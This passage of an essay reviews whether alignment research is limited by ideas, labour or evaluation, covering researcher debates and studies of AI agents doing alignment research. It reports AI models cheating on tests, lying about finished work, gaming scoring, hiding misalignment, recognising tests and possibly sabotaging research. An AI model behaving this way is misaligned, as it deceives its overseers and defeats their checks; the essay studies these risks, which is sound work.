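The history of science doesn't fit the test neatly. Besides Turing's machine, Ngo gives quantum mechanics as a possible counterexample, since physicists first saw quantisation as a hack to make their equations work. One commenter objected that Ngo judged Darwin's and Einstein's ideas in their mature form but Turing's before it had produced any results, and expected most great solutions to depend on some earlier step that would have failed the test. Ngo replied that Darwin and Einstein had also needed a long time to turn their insights into theories,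 decades in Darwin's case.

Another commenter suggested using the test to judge a claimed breakthrough but not to choose what to work on. That seems right, because a researcher who dropped every unconvincing idea in 1900 would have dropped quantisation.

### Fields that advance by small gains

Ngo's examples come from fields that a single idea transformed. Other fields advance mainly through many small improvements. A commenter on one of the pessimists' essays made this point about medicine, mechanical engineering, education and computer chess, and it also applies to AI. The gains from better training data, network designs, optimisers, code and chips mostly multiply, so five independent improvements of 20 per cent make a system about 2.5 times as efficient (1.2^5), though none of them would count as a great insight.

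The reply was that such fields have already solved their central problem, so only small ones remain. The commenter answered that many people did not notice when deep learning solved its central problem, and some may still not have. So it can be reasonable to bet on an approach that is not obviously enough.

A mechanical engineer in the same discussion gave the example of a new surgical robot, which falls between these extremes. The bottleneck there is usually working out the requirements, such as which tools the robot must hold and how far it must move. If the requirements are wrong, even the best design will be wrong. In a standardised field such as aerospace, engineers know the requirements much better and progress comes from many small improvements. Today's chatbots resemble the standardised case because developers can say fairly well what they want and test for it, whereas people disagree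 about even the requirements for a superintelligence.

Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025) makes a fuller case for steady work. He writes that no "magic" insight will solve AI safety, just as none has solved computer security. Both need several layers of defence and infrastructure that is in place before it is needed. A new way to find software vulnerabilities would help little if companies could not send out signed updates. Adoption is also slow. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for producing digital fingerprints of files, had weaknesses, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

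Layered safeguards work very well if they fail independently. Three safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in ten would together miss only one in a thousand. That figure doesn't hold if the safeguards are copies of one model with the same blind spots, or if the system they guard against is clever enough to look for actions that all three miss. Soares is worried about a capable opponent, the case in which the calculation is least reliable.

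Barak also compares AI with aviation, where about one commercial flight in 16 million has a fatal accident. Aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold, halving them every seven or eight years. Barak uses this example to warn against complacency, because AI will not have 50 years and has no single outcome to track like a safe landing.

He argues against relying on one brilliant idea, but he leaves plenty of room for smaller ones. In 2025 he said that nobody knew how to make an AI follow its instructions as reliably as high-stakes uses require. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he says the field needs ways to use more compute to improve honesty, monitoring and obedience, and that finding them will take repeated experiments. Constitutional AI, which was one such way, was both an idea and a feat of engineering.

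### Why the field might neglect the hard part

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, suggests that a busy field might still lack the ideas it needs because most of its researchers work on easier problems instead of the ones that need solving. His *The Field of AI Alignment*, from December 2024, compares most alignment research to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, even though he lost them in the park.

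Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even if, say, someone has tampered with the camera guarding a diamond. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the field will be working on easy problems, whether or not those matter.

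Wentworth also thinks many people avoid the hard problems. A researcher who asks how to solve a problem without trusting the sensors at all may see nowhere to start, return to something easier and justify the choice afterwards. He suggests recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

The selection effect is plausible, and it fits Anthropic's quick progress on blackmail, which was easy to measure. But Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and he notes that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones. Debate is also an odd example of an easy problem, since theorists needed five years to find a partial answer to obfuscated arguments.

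Soares, too, blames the choice of problems. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he says a big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody seems to work on the most central obstacles, such as how to aim a powerful system at any chosen goal. He calls it "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because he thinks alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. If so few people work on these obstacles, that would partly explain the shortage of ideas.

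However, more people may not help much if their work does not "stack", Soares's word for adding up. He has tried several ways of getting leading researchers to pursue one direction together, and says none worked. In his deliberately crude model, every researcher's vision succeeds after 30 years of study, so adding more researchers never brings a solution sooner than 30 years after the first researcher began.

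A commenter found the fixed period strange. Suppose instead that each project has the same chance of succeeding every year, with an average wait of 30 years. The first of n independent projects would then succeed after 30/n years on average, so ten projects would need only three years, as if everyone had worked together perfectly. But if every approach needs 20 years of groundwork that nobody can hurry, followed by an average of ten years of searching, the first of ten projects would succeed after 21 years on average, and the first of a hundred after 20.1.

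Work on debate has been more cumulative than Soares's model suggests. Each new set of rules addressed a stated weakness in the previous set, and outsiders repaired a faulty proof. These researchers shared a formal problem, unlike the rival schools Soares describes.

### Failures that nobody can see

Building and testing works only if people can recognise a failure. Wentworth points out that a system able to tamper with its sensors could make problems undetectable, so researchers would not know what to correct.

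Hubinger argues that the failures seen so far were the easy kind, because misaligned models wrote down their bad reasoning, misbehaved openly and mistook invented scenarios for real ones. He expects more capable models to hide their misalignment better. He worries most about a model trained on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, where gathering money and influence helps it succeed. Such a model might acquire lasting goals of its own and pretend to be aligned to keep them. Training that rewards only results would then stop correcting those goals, because the results would already look good.

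Developers would therefore need a training process they trust in advance, because they can't reliably check how the model turned out. Hubinger calls this "one-shotting alignment". It is close to Soares's first critical test, but Hubinger proposes to prepare for it largely by experiment. Researchers can build "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a known fault, and practise finding and removing it. They can also use interpretability, since a more capable model may be better at acting aligned in a test but is not clearly better at keeping the pretence out of its internal processing. Christiano likewise wanted researchers to create small examples of the failures they fear.

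Researchers can learn from the failures in these experiments, but they can still only guess whether the lessons will carry over to a model that hides its faults unprompted.

### Who has changed position

Leike became more optimistic over 2025. At the start of the year he wrote an internal memo at Anthropic about his worry that reinforcement learning was producing models that cheated on tests and lied. He now says the memo "didn't age well". In automated audits, where one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour and another scores the result, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Leike was most impressed by how well simple interventions worked.

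That is good evidence that execution limited alignment progress on the models of 2025. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, as Leike himself says. His team spent much of the year trying to improve oversight of hard tasks without clear right answers, made little progress and does not really know why.

He is not too worried about this, partly because decisions that need research taste take up only a very small share of his team's time. But if judgement takes 5 per cent of the time, research can go only 20 times as fast even if AI makes everything else instantaneous. After that, only better or faster judgement will help.

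Hubinger has changed his view less. At the start of 2024 he gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that training larger base models would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment. He has since cut that to 1 to 5 per cent because larger models have remained predictors without goals of their own. He had estimated the danger from training on long tasks at 20 to 25 per cent. He still considers that danger the most concerning, and says it has hardly had a chance to appear because developers have done little such training.

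Hubinger places alignment on a scale of difficulty drawn by his colleague Chris Olah, which includes the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP. Removing misbehaviour that people can easily detect would be a steam-engine problem. Hubinger thinks alignment may well be as hard as Apollo, and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. Apollo's engineers already had the physics they needed, so even a researcher who is very worried about alignment may expect it to require an enormous engineering effort more than a new theory.

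In reply to Hubinger, one commenter gave a reason to be more hopeful. They said older theories had predicted ruthless optimisers, but today's systems behave more like a multitude of humans, so the field has already learned something about the hard part of the problem.

Christiano sounds more pessimistic than in 2023, when he thought solving tractable problems gave a good chance of aligning modestly superhuman AI. Patel (2026) summarises his current view in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November. Christiano expects better scoring and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AIs will find the solution during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself.

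These views are compatible, because a modestly superhuman system is a much easier target than a superintelligence. Christiano now gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

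In August 2026 Yudkowsky told Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, that current human institutions probably could not align superintelligence. Irving raised his hand to signal strong disagreement, according to *Transcript* (2026), a record of the event by the LessWrong user gustaf.

### Disagreements about words and about the world

Leike and Soares mean different things by progress. Leike can point to models that behave much better in audits. Soares complains that AI companies use the word "alignment" for superficial results, and asks whether anyone could aim a superintelligence. Leike agrees that nobody can do this yet, and Soares could accept all the audit scores without becoming more hopeful.

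*Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, by Barak, proposes another goal, which is for an AI to comply reliably with a detailed specification and interpret it as a reasonable person would. Barak compares this to a legal system, with its hundreds of thousands of pages of rules and its courts to settle contradictions. A goal with that many parts seems to need many contributions, whereas a single missing theory seems more likely to be the obstacle if the goal is to make one powerful mind want the right thing.

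Even if everyone used the same words, some disagreements would remain, including one about how capable AI will be when the hard problems appear. If they appear only well above human level, AI systems whose research people can still check may have time to solve them. But people will need the missing concepts before they can trust those systems at all if the problems appear at about human level.

Leike expects to have that time. He thinks developers need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and that they could understand its work. Wentworth's side replies that the AI might produce "slop", research that looks fine to a human reader but fails on later, very different systems. Developers would have to know how to recognise slop before they handed over the research, and by then they would have solved the core of the problem themselves.

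The commenter who had listed medicine and computer chess asked whether people would also need a complete theory before handing the work to aliens or to another group of humans. The other side replied that aliens would get everyone killed in the same way, but that with humans it would depend on the details. The commenter thought people could judge whether an AI was trustworthy from its judgement on other matters, and that careful use of current methods might reduce the risk of a handover to superintelligence to perhaps 25 per cent. The other side could not think of any current technique that would plausibly still work.

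## What happens when AI agents supply both the ideas and the labour?

In two 2026 studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme, researchers gave AI agents an alignment problem, computing power and a score to improve, and left them to devise and test methods. These studies are the closest the field has to a controlled experiment on ideas and execution. While RLHF and debate were being developed, the ideas, the engineers and the models all changed over the same years, but with agents, researchers can restart from the same point and change one input, such as the source of the ideas. Both studies used problems with a numerical score, and research that is hard to check may go differently.

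### The weak-to-strong task

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong problem, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. They wrote that alignment had far more promising directions than people to pursue them, and wanted to find out whether computing power could make up for the shortage of researchers.

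The teacher, a model with half a billion parameters, judged which of two chat answers was better. The student, a model eight times larger, learned from these judgements, including the wrong ones. The measure of success is again the performance gap recovered (PGR). The baseline here is the teacher's score, and the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher judges 60 per cent of pairs correctly and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that scores 64.6 per cent has recovered 4.6 of the 20 percentage points, so its PGR is 0.23. At 79.4 per cent, its PGR would be 0.97.

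Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. Each agent had its own workspace, and they shared their findings and code. They could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR back. Their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

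At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents' lead could therefore come from better ideas or from more attempts.

Some of the agents' methods were small changes to known ones. One reached 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them at half the learning rate. The researchers had already tried training on confident labels, so the agent mainly added a second stage, which counts as execution. Another method reached 0.78 by estimating how often the teacher was wrong about each kind of example and correcting its labels accordingly. That is closer to an idea, although statisticians have modelled unreliable labellers in similar ways for decades.

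The agents succeeded in many research directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. A human team with a limited budget would probably have skipped them.

### From the test problem to a product

Wen and colleagues next applied two of the agents' methods to judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems, allowing tuning but no changes to the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it did twice as well as the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. This method relied heavily on the larger model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

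The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* covered this failure as prominently as the original success.

It is hard to know whether the method failed because the idea depends on a quirk of the small models or because it needed more engineering. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting one, which had scored 0.78. That method needs the larger model to clearly prefer one of two answers before training, and on the production data its preferences were too weak. The researchers had measured these preferences only by asking the model for a single letter, A or B. They suspect that letting it reason first might have worked, but they did not try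 it.

### Vague hints and ready-made ideas

Agents without individual instructions soon settled on the same few approaches, especially self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues therefore gave each agent on another team a different, deliberately vague hint, such as to use interpretability tools or to give some training examples more weight than others. This was the team that reached a PGR of 0.97. The team without hints still reached almost three times the human PGR, but it learned more slowly and stopped lower.

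To measure variety, the researchers sorted every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix. The entropy is 0 bits if all the agents are working in one family, 1 bit if they are spread evenly over two, and 2 bits if they are spread evenly over four. Entropy fell quickly in the team without hints and stayed much higher in the team with hints.

So a little human input about ideas helped a lot, even though it included almost no guidance on what to do. But the comparison involved only one team of each kind, and some of the difference may be luck.

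The agents did much worse when given more detailed input, in the form of a large pool of specific research ideas that Wen and colleagues had Claude write. The pool leaned towards self-training again. Many ideas that sounded well founded did not work, and agents that had committed to them kept using computing time on them after the first bad result, when they would otherwise have moved on. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps from proposal to plan to code. With more freedom, they tested a doubtful assumption using little computing time before starting a full training run. These findings come from development runs, which the team did not repeat at full scale.

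These findings make it hard to draw a sharp line between ideas and execution. The agents' best methods count as ideas, because anyone could have written them down beforehand. But the agents found them by looking at the results of their last experiment, and ideas written without such results were of little use. If that is typical, a field short of execution will also look short of ideas, because it runs too few experiments to generate them.

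People are not very good at judging untested ideas either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals that nobody had carried out. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when researchers had discussed their disagreements in pairs and felt strongly confident. On a final set of 92 clearer comparisons, Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60 per cent of the time. These figures measure only agreement with other people, because nobody ran the proposals to see which would have worked.

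### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) moved on to ten problems closer to those developers deal with, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 received a survey of published methods, then had up to 48 hours to find a training method that made a small open model behave better. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and could not use answers from a stronger model.

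Every problem had three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how much the method raised the score on each one, as a share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these shares with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, closing 64 per cent of one gap and 25 per cent of the other gives √(0.64 × 0.25), or 40 per cent. Closing 90 per cent of one gap and none of the other gives zero. A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

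The agents proposed 1,601 methods. The best method for each problem closed between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented.

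| Problem | Best human score (%) | Agents' best score (%) | Hours for agents to pass the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 68 | 82 | 9.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 10 | 67 | 14.5 |
| Sycophancy | 12 | 26 | 7.4 |
| Social bias | 0 | 60 | 6.7 |
| Power seeking | 23 | 41 | 3.5 |
| Prompt injection | 15 | 79 | 2.8 |
| Reward hacking | 0 | 96 | 0.0 |

The human scores in the table don't take into account the check on general abilities. The only human idea for power seeking failed that check. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to outscore the best human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the GPU, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

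### Why the contest was uneven

The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods for most problems. The scoring made this matter more, because a first attempt that improved two benchmarks but left a third unchanged would score zero. All nine human ideas for social bias and reward hacking scored zero.

Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates the agents' performance. If all 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of three points, the method with the highest score would still appear about eight points better than it was. That error could explain more than half of the agents' lead on sycophancy, but very little of their 57-point lead on jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison, and they acknowledge that researchers at leading laboratories might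 have done better.

The two best ideas for reducing deception were much the same. Both had the small model answer a question plainly, then trained it to give the same answer when a user pressed it to say something else. Both also included examples meant to stop the model from simply contradicting everyone. The agent did this more systematically, with pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The agent's higher score probably came mostly from repeated revision, since a person had thought of the main idea in a single working day.

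### Did the agents need human ideas?

Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea first had to implement it faithfully. They could then improve it, or drop it if something else clearly worked better. Both sets of runs ended with similar scores.

For jailbreaks, the researchers gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. These teams began with more variety than teams that shared one idea (1.9 bits of entropy against 1.5), but the difference disappeared after about 20 methods. Teams without any human idea finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error.

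The agents still relied heavily on people's ideas. Every run began with the survey of published methods, which people had invented. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference learning, mostly DPO. The revised version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, warns that the comparison tests only whether it helps to have a person choose the direction, not whether human ideas help.

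Two further experiments on sycophancy withheld ideas from the agents. In the first, agents without internet access closed 29.4 per cent of the gap when they had the survey and 20.7 per cent when they did not. This only suggests that the survey helped, because each figure comes from one run and repeated runs differed by more than these two figures do.

The second experiment had a much larger effect. Chen and colleagues allowed the agents to use only plain imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, but let them construct almost any examples. The agents closed just 4.5 per cent of the gap, even though they proposed more methods than in any other version. The researchers then allowed one more technique, training the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives to each possible next word, and the agents closed 18.7 per cent of the gap. Without restrictions,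 they closed 26.4 per cent.

These are single runs too, but the gap is hard to dismiss. Agents that lacked the right concept could not make up for it with more work, while 30 more ideas did not help agents that had the literature. Both results fit the min case of the production function if the field already had more ideas than it could use. For these ten problems, published research seems to have contained most of the concepts needed, but the field had lacked somebody to try 150 versions of them.

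Across the ten problems, Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of the agents' ideas and their results, so Wen and colleagues' finding about vague hints does not carry over to these problems. Perhaps variety matters most when nobody knows which approach is promising, as with weak-to-strong training. For sycophancy or jailbreaks, a literature survey is enough to find a good direction.

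### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The last experiment was closer to real development. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some alignment-related training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. The agents could only create training data, not change the training method.

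In about 60 hours, the agents tested more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public data sets, while Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat. On an automated audit, the best solution closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

Three days of agents' work could not necessarily have replaced Anthropic's alignment training, because the agents targeted the ten problems that the audit measured, while Anthropic had to prepare the model for everything its customers might do. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether such gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which can undo them. Still, if 2,400 examples can help this much with known problems, the need for large amounts of human labelling probably no longer limits progress on them.

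### Choosing the next experiment

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often thought coming up with ideas would be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Two researchers instead thought AI could easily produce many ideas but would have difficulty telling the good ones from the bad.

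The interviews were about AI research in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject.

A year later, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured one part of this skill by separating the choice of experiments from the programming. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret their results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

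Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing time different researchers need to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best human attempt on each task, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Because there were only eight tasks, the true figure could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

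Dividing the work did not seem to hurt performance. Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when another copy wrote the code and 0.80 when it did everything itself. Choosing experiments and programming them look like separate jobs on these tasks, although the agents' work on weak-to-strong training shows that new ideas can depend closely on recent results.

The results contradict the expectation that models would be good programmers with poor judgement about experiments. They provide much less evidence about original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access classify 540 final submissions by how much they added to published work. It found no component that was missing from the literature, either in those submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts did not invent anything by this standard either. They combined published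 techniques unchanged in 72 per cent of their submissions, tuned a known recipe in 20 per cent, and changed a technique's structure in 8 per cent. People and models have little reason to invent new techniques for a task they can do well with known ones in 40 hours of computing time.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, which is where critics of current alignment research think the field goes wrong. And the models have improved more in speed than in the quality of their final results. That quality, measured without regard to computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

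When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had worked only with a visible score, so they might also have done worse under these conditions.

### The limit moves to the design of evaluations

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic agrees, and suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for weaker judgement about which ideas are promising.

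The best evidence comes from runs in which Chen and colleagues gave agents only one benchmark. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. Its method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on the benchmark it was given. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, the method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9 per cent on the other.

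The researchers repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each working on a different benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods. A typical agent's best method closed 69, 24 and 79 per cent of the gap on the three benchmarks. But when the researchers tested each team's winning method on benchmarks the team had not used, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

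These agents had plenty of ideas and labour, and they were good at raising their target score. More of either would have raised it further without making the models any safer. But when the same kind of agent had to raise scores on several different benchmarks at once, its methods generalised. People had chosen those benchmarks, reading about 25 examples and 25 model answers for each before accepting it.

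Even a good set of benchmarks stops being informative at some point. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on a ten-point audit, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking brought this down to 5.4, and the winning method brought it down to 5.7. The winning method had better benchmark scores than the mid-ranked one, but no measurable improvement in the model's behaviour in open-ended conversations. Chen and colleagues are unsure why. The benchmarks may have contained no more useful information, or such a small model may not be able to behave much better.

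The check on general abilities also used just a few hundred test questions, so it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods all passed, but each made the model somewhat worse at following instructions. Some agents in both studies also gamed the scoring.

A better evaluation for deception still takes both ideas and execution. Somebody has to decide what counts as deception, then write, run and check hundreds of test cases. Agents can probably do much of the work on the test cases, but they cannot start on a problem that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues list this as a weakness of their approach, since there is no benchmark for the agents to improve when a failure first appears in a new, more capable model.

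## Is the scarce input the ability to tell whether a method works?

The agents that worked on a single jailbreak benchmark produced hundreds of methods and raised their scores without making the models safer. Some researchers think the whole field risks the same outcome. On this view, progress is limited by the ability to tell whether a method works, rather than by ideas or execution, because both are wasted when researchers cannot judge their results.

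Suppose researchers try 100 methods, of which ten work. Their test passes 90 per cent of the methods that work and 30 per cent of those that don't, so nine good methods and 27 bad ones pass. A developer who picks one of the 36 at random has a 25 per cent chance of getting a good one. With twice as many ideas and engineers, the researchers could try 200 methods, but 18 good ones and 54 bad ones would pass, and the chance would still be 25 per cent. If they instead improve the test so that it passes only 3 per cent of the bad methods, the chance rises to 77 per cent.

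A shortage of good tests is also easy to miss, because a poor test can make 36 methods look successful. When a field lacks ideas or engineers, its researchers notice because they have nothing to show.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) makes a detailed case for worrying about this. It examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the alignment research for the next. At each step, people and agents combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

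Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the plan could fail because honest agents and careful people reach a wrong conclusion and don't notice. They set aside two other possibilities. The agents might sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next model, though in that case the developers would at least know it.

They follow Jan Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether someone has met them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

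Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement on them is systematically wrong, because training a model on people's approval then teaches it to make the mistakes that people don't notice. Fuzziness alone need not be a problem. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so they can train a model to do the same.

Work that looks crisp often requires judgements of this kind. An agent that tests a model for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did.

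### Why deployment is not a safe test

To make a model more capable, researchers can train it, measure it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. To measure alignment in the same way, they would have to test whether a model misbehaves when it has the power to do serious harm, and nobody can safely give it that power. Researchers instead use proxies, including honesty tests, model organisms and probes of a model's activations, and then judge how much each proxy reveals about the model in real use. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies that describe misalignment in human terms need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

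More testing solves only part of the problem. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Ten times as many tests without a failure would lower that limit to about 3 in 100,000. But the limit applies only to situations like the tests, and a model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently outside them.

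Other sciences survive bad judgement because later results correct it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, without good evidence. They gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, and the mistake had done no great harm. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment it might come too late, because a developer who wrongly judged a model safe might discover the error only after deploying it.

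The argument is about future models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, so for now developers can still learn from failures in deployment and survive them.

### Five studies with one assumption

Even if every study is sound, combining their evidence is hard. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models acquire their character. If the theory is wrong, all ten may mislead in the same direction.

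Suppose developers start with a 10 per cent probability that a new model is scheming. They run five studies with different methods, and the model passes them all. A model that isn't scheming always passes. A schemer that cannot recognise a test has a one in eight chance of passing each study, while a schemer that can recognise one passes every time. The developers think that if the model is a schemer, there is a 20 per cent chance that it can recognise tests. Its chance of passing any one study is therefore

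0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3

Someone who treats the five studies as independent will calculate the chance of a schemer passing them all as 0.3^5, or 0.0024. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model is scheming:

(0.1 × 0.0024) / (0.1 × 0.0024 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.00027, or about 1 in 3,700.

But a schemer that recognises one test recognises all five. Its true chance of passing them all is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125^5, or just over 0.2. The probability that the model is scheming is then 0.02 / 0.92, or about 1 in 46. The mistaken assessment understates the risk by a factor of 80, although none of the studies contains an error.

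| Evidence | Probability that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| Before any study | 10% |
| One study | 3.2% |
| Five studies, treated as independent | 0.027% |
| Five studies, allowing for the shared assumption | 2.2% |
| The same five, once the chance that a schemer recognises tests is only 2% | 0.22% |

The last four studies lower the risk only from 3.2 to 2.2 per cent, and a thousand more like them would not lower it further. Evidence about the shared assumption is much more useful. If the developers could show that a schemer would have only a 2 per cent chance of recognising the tests, the risk would fall tenfold without any further studies.

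In the example, the developers know which assumption the studies share. In practice they may not, and comparing the studies in pairs is not enough to find out. If you toss two fair coins and record whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads and whether they match, any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that relied on models being unable to do this will fail at once.

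### Why AI-written research may be harder to check

People make correlated mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents. Copies of one model share their training, so they tend to go wrong in the same way. Training also rewards work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will mostly be the kinds reviewers are worst at spotting. Some will look nothing like human errors. For example, an agent might reveal an experiment's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Agents also write so much that reviewers may hurry. Finally, an alignment solution for superintelligence may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

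Some evidence suggests that agents misrepresent their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 per cent of samples. Developers caught these cases, however, and nobody has measured how often an agent's mistakes in alignment research get past human reviewers.

### Two proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for tasks that people are bad at judging. One is to train them on easier tasks and rely on generalisation. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will also get good at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Nobody can check directly whether the skill has carried over,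 since that would require judging the harder task.

Much of the work on this remedy is execution. A competent team could already train a model on various easier tasks and compare how well each kind of training prepares it for finished research problems it has never seen. These experiments would show which training carried over to problems with known answers. But predicting how a more capable model will behave on problems without known answers probably requires an idea the field doesn't have, a theory of generalisation.

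The other remedy is scalable oversight, which includes debate and other ways of splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the pieces will still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Splitting the task helps only if people judge the pieces better than the whole. Researchers can test this by giving non-experts questions that experts can answer and comparing how well they do under different procedures, which is again engineering execution.

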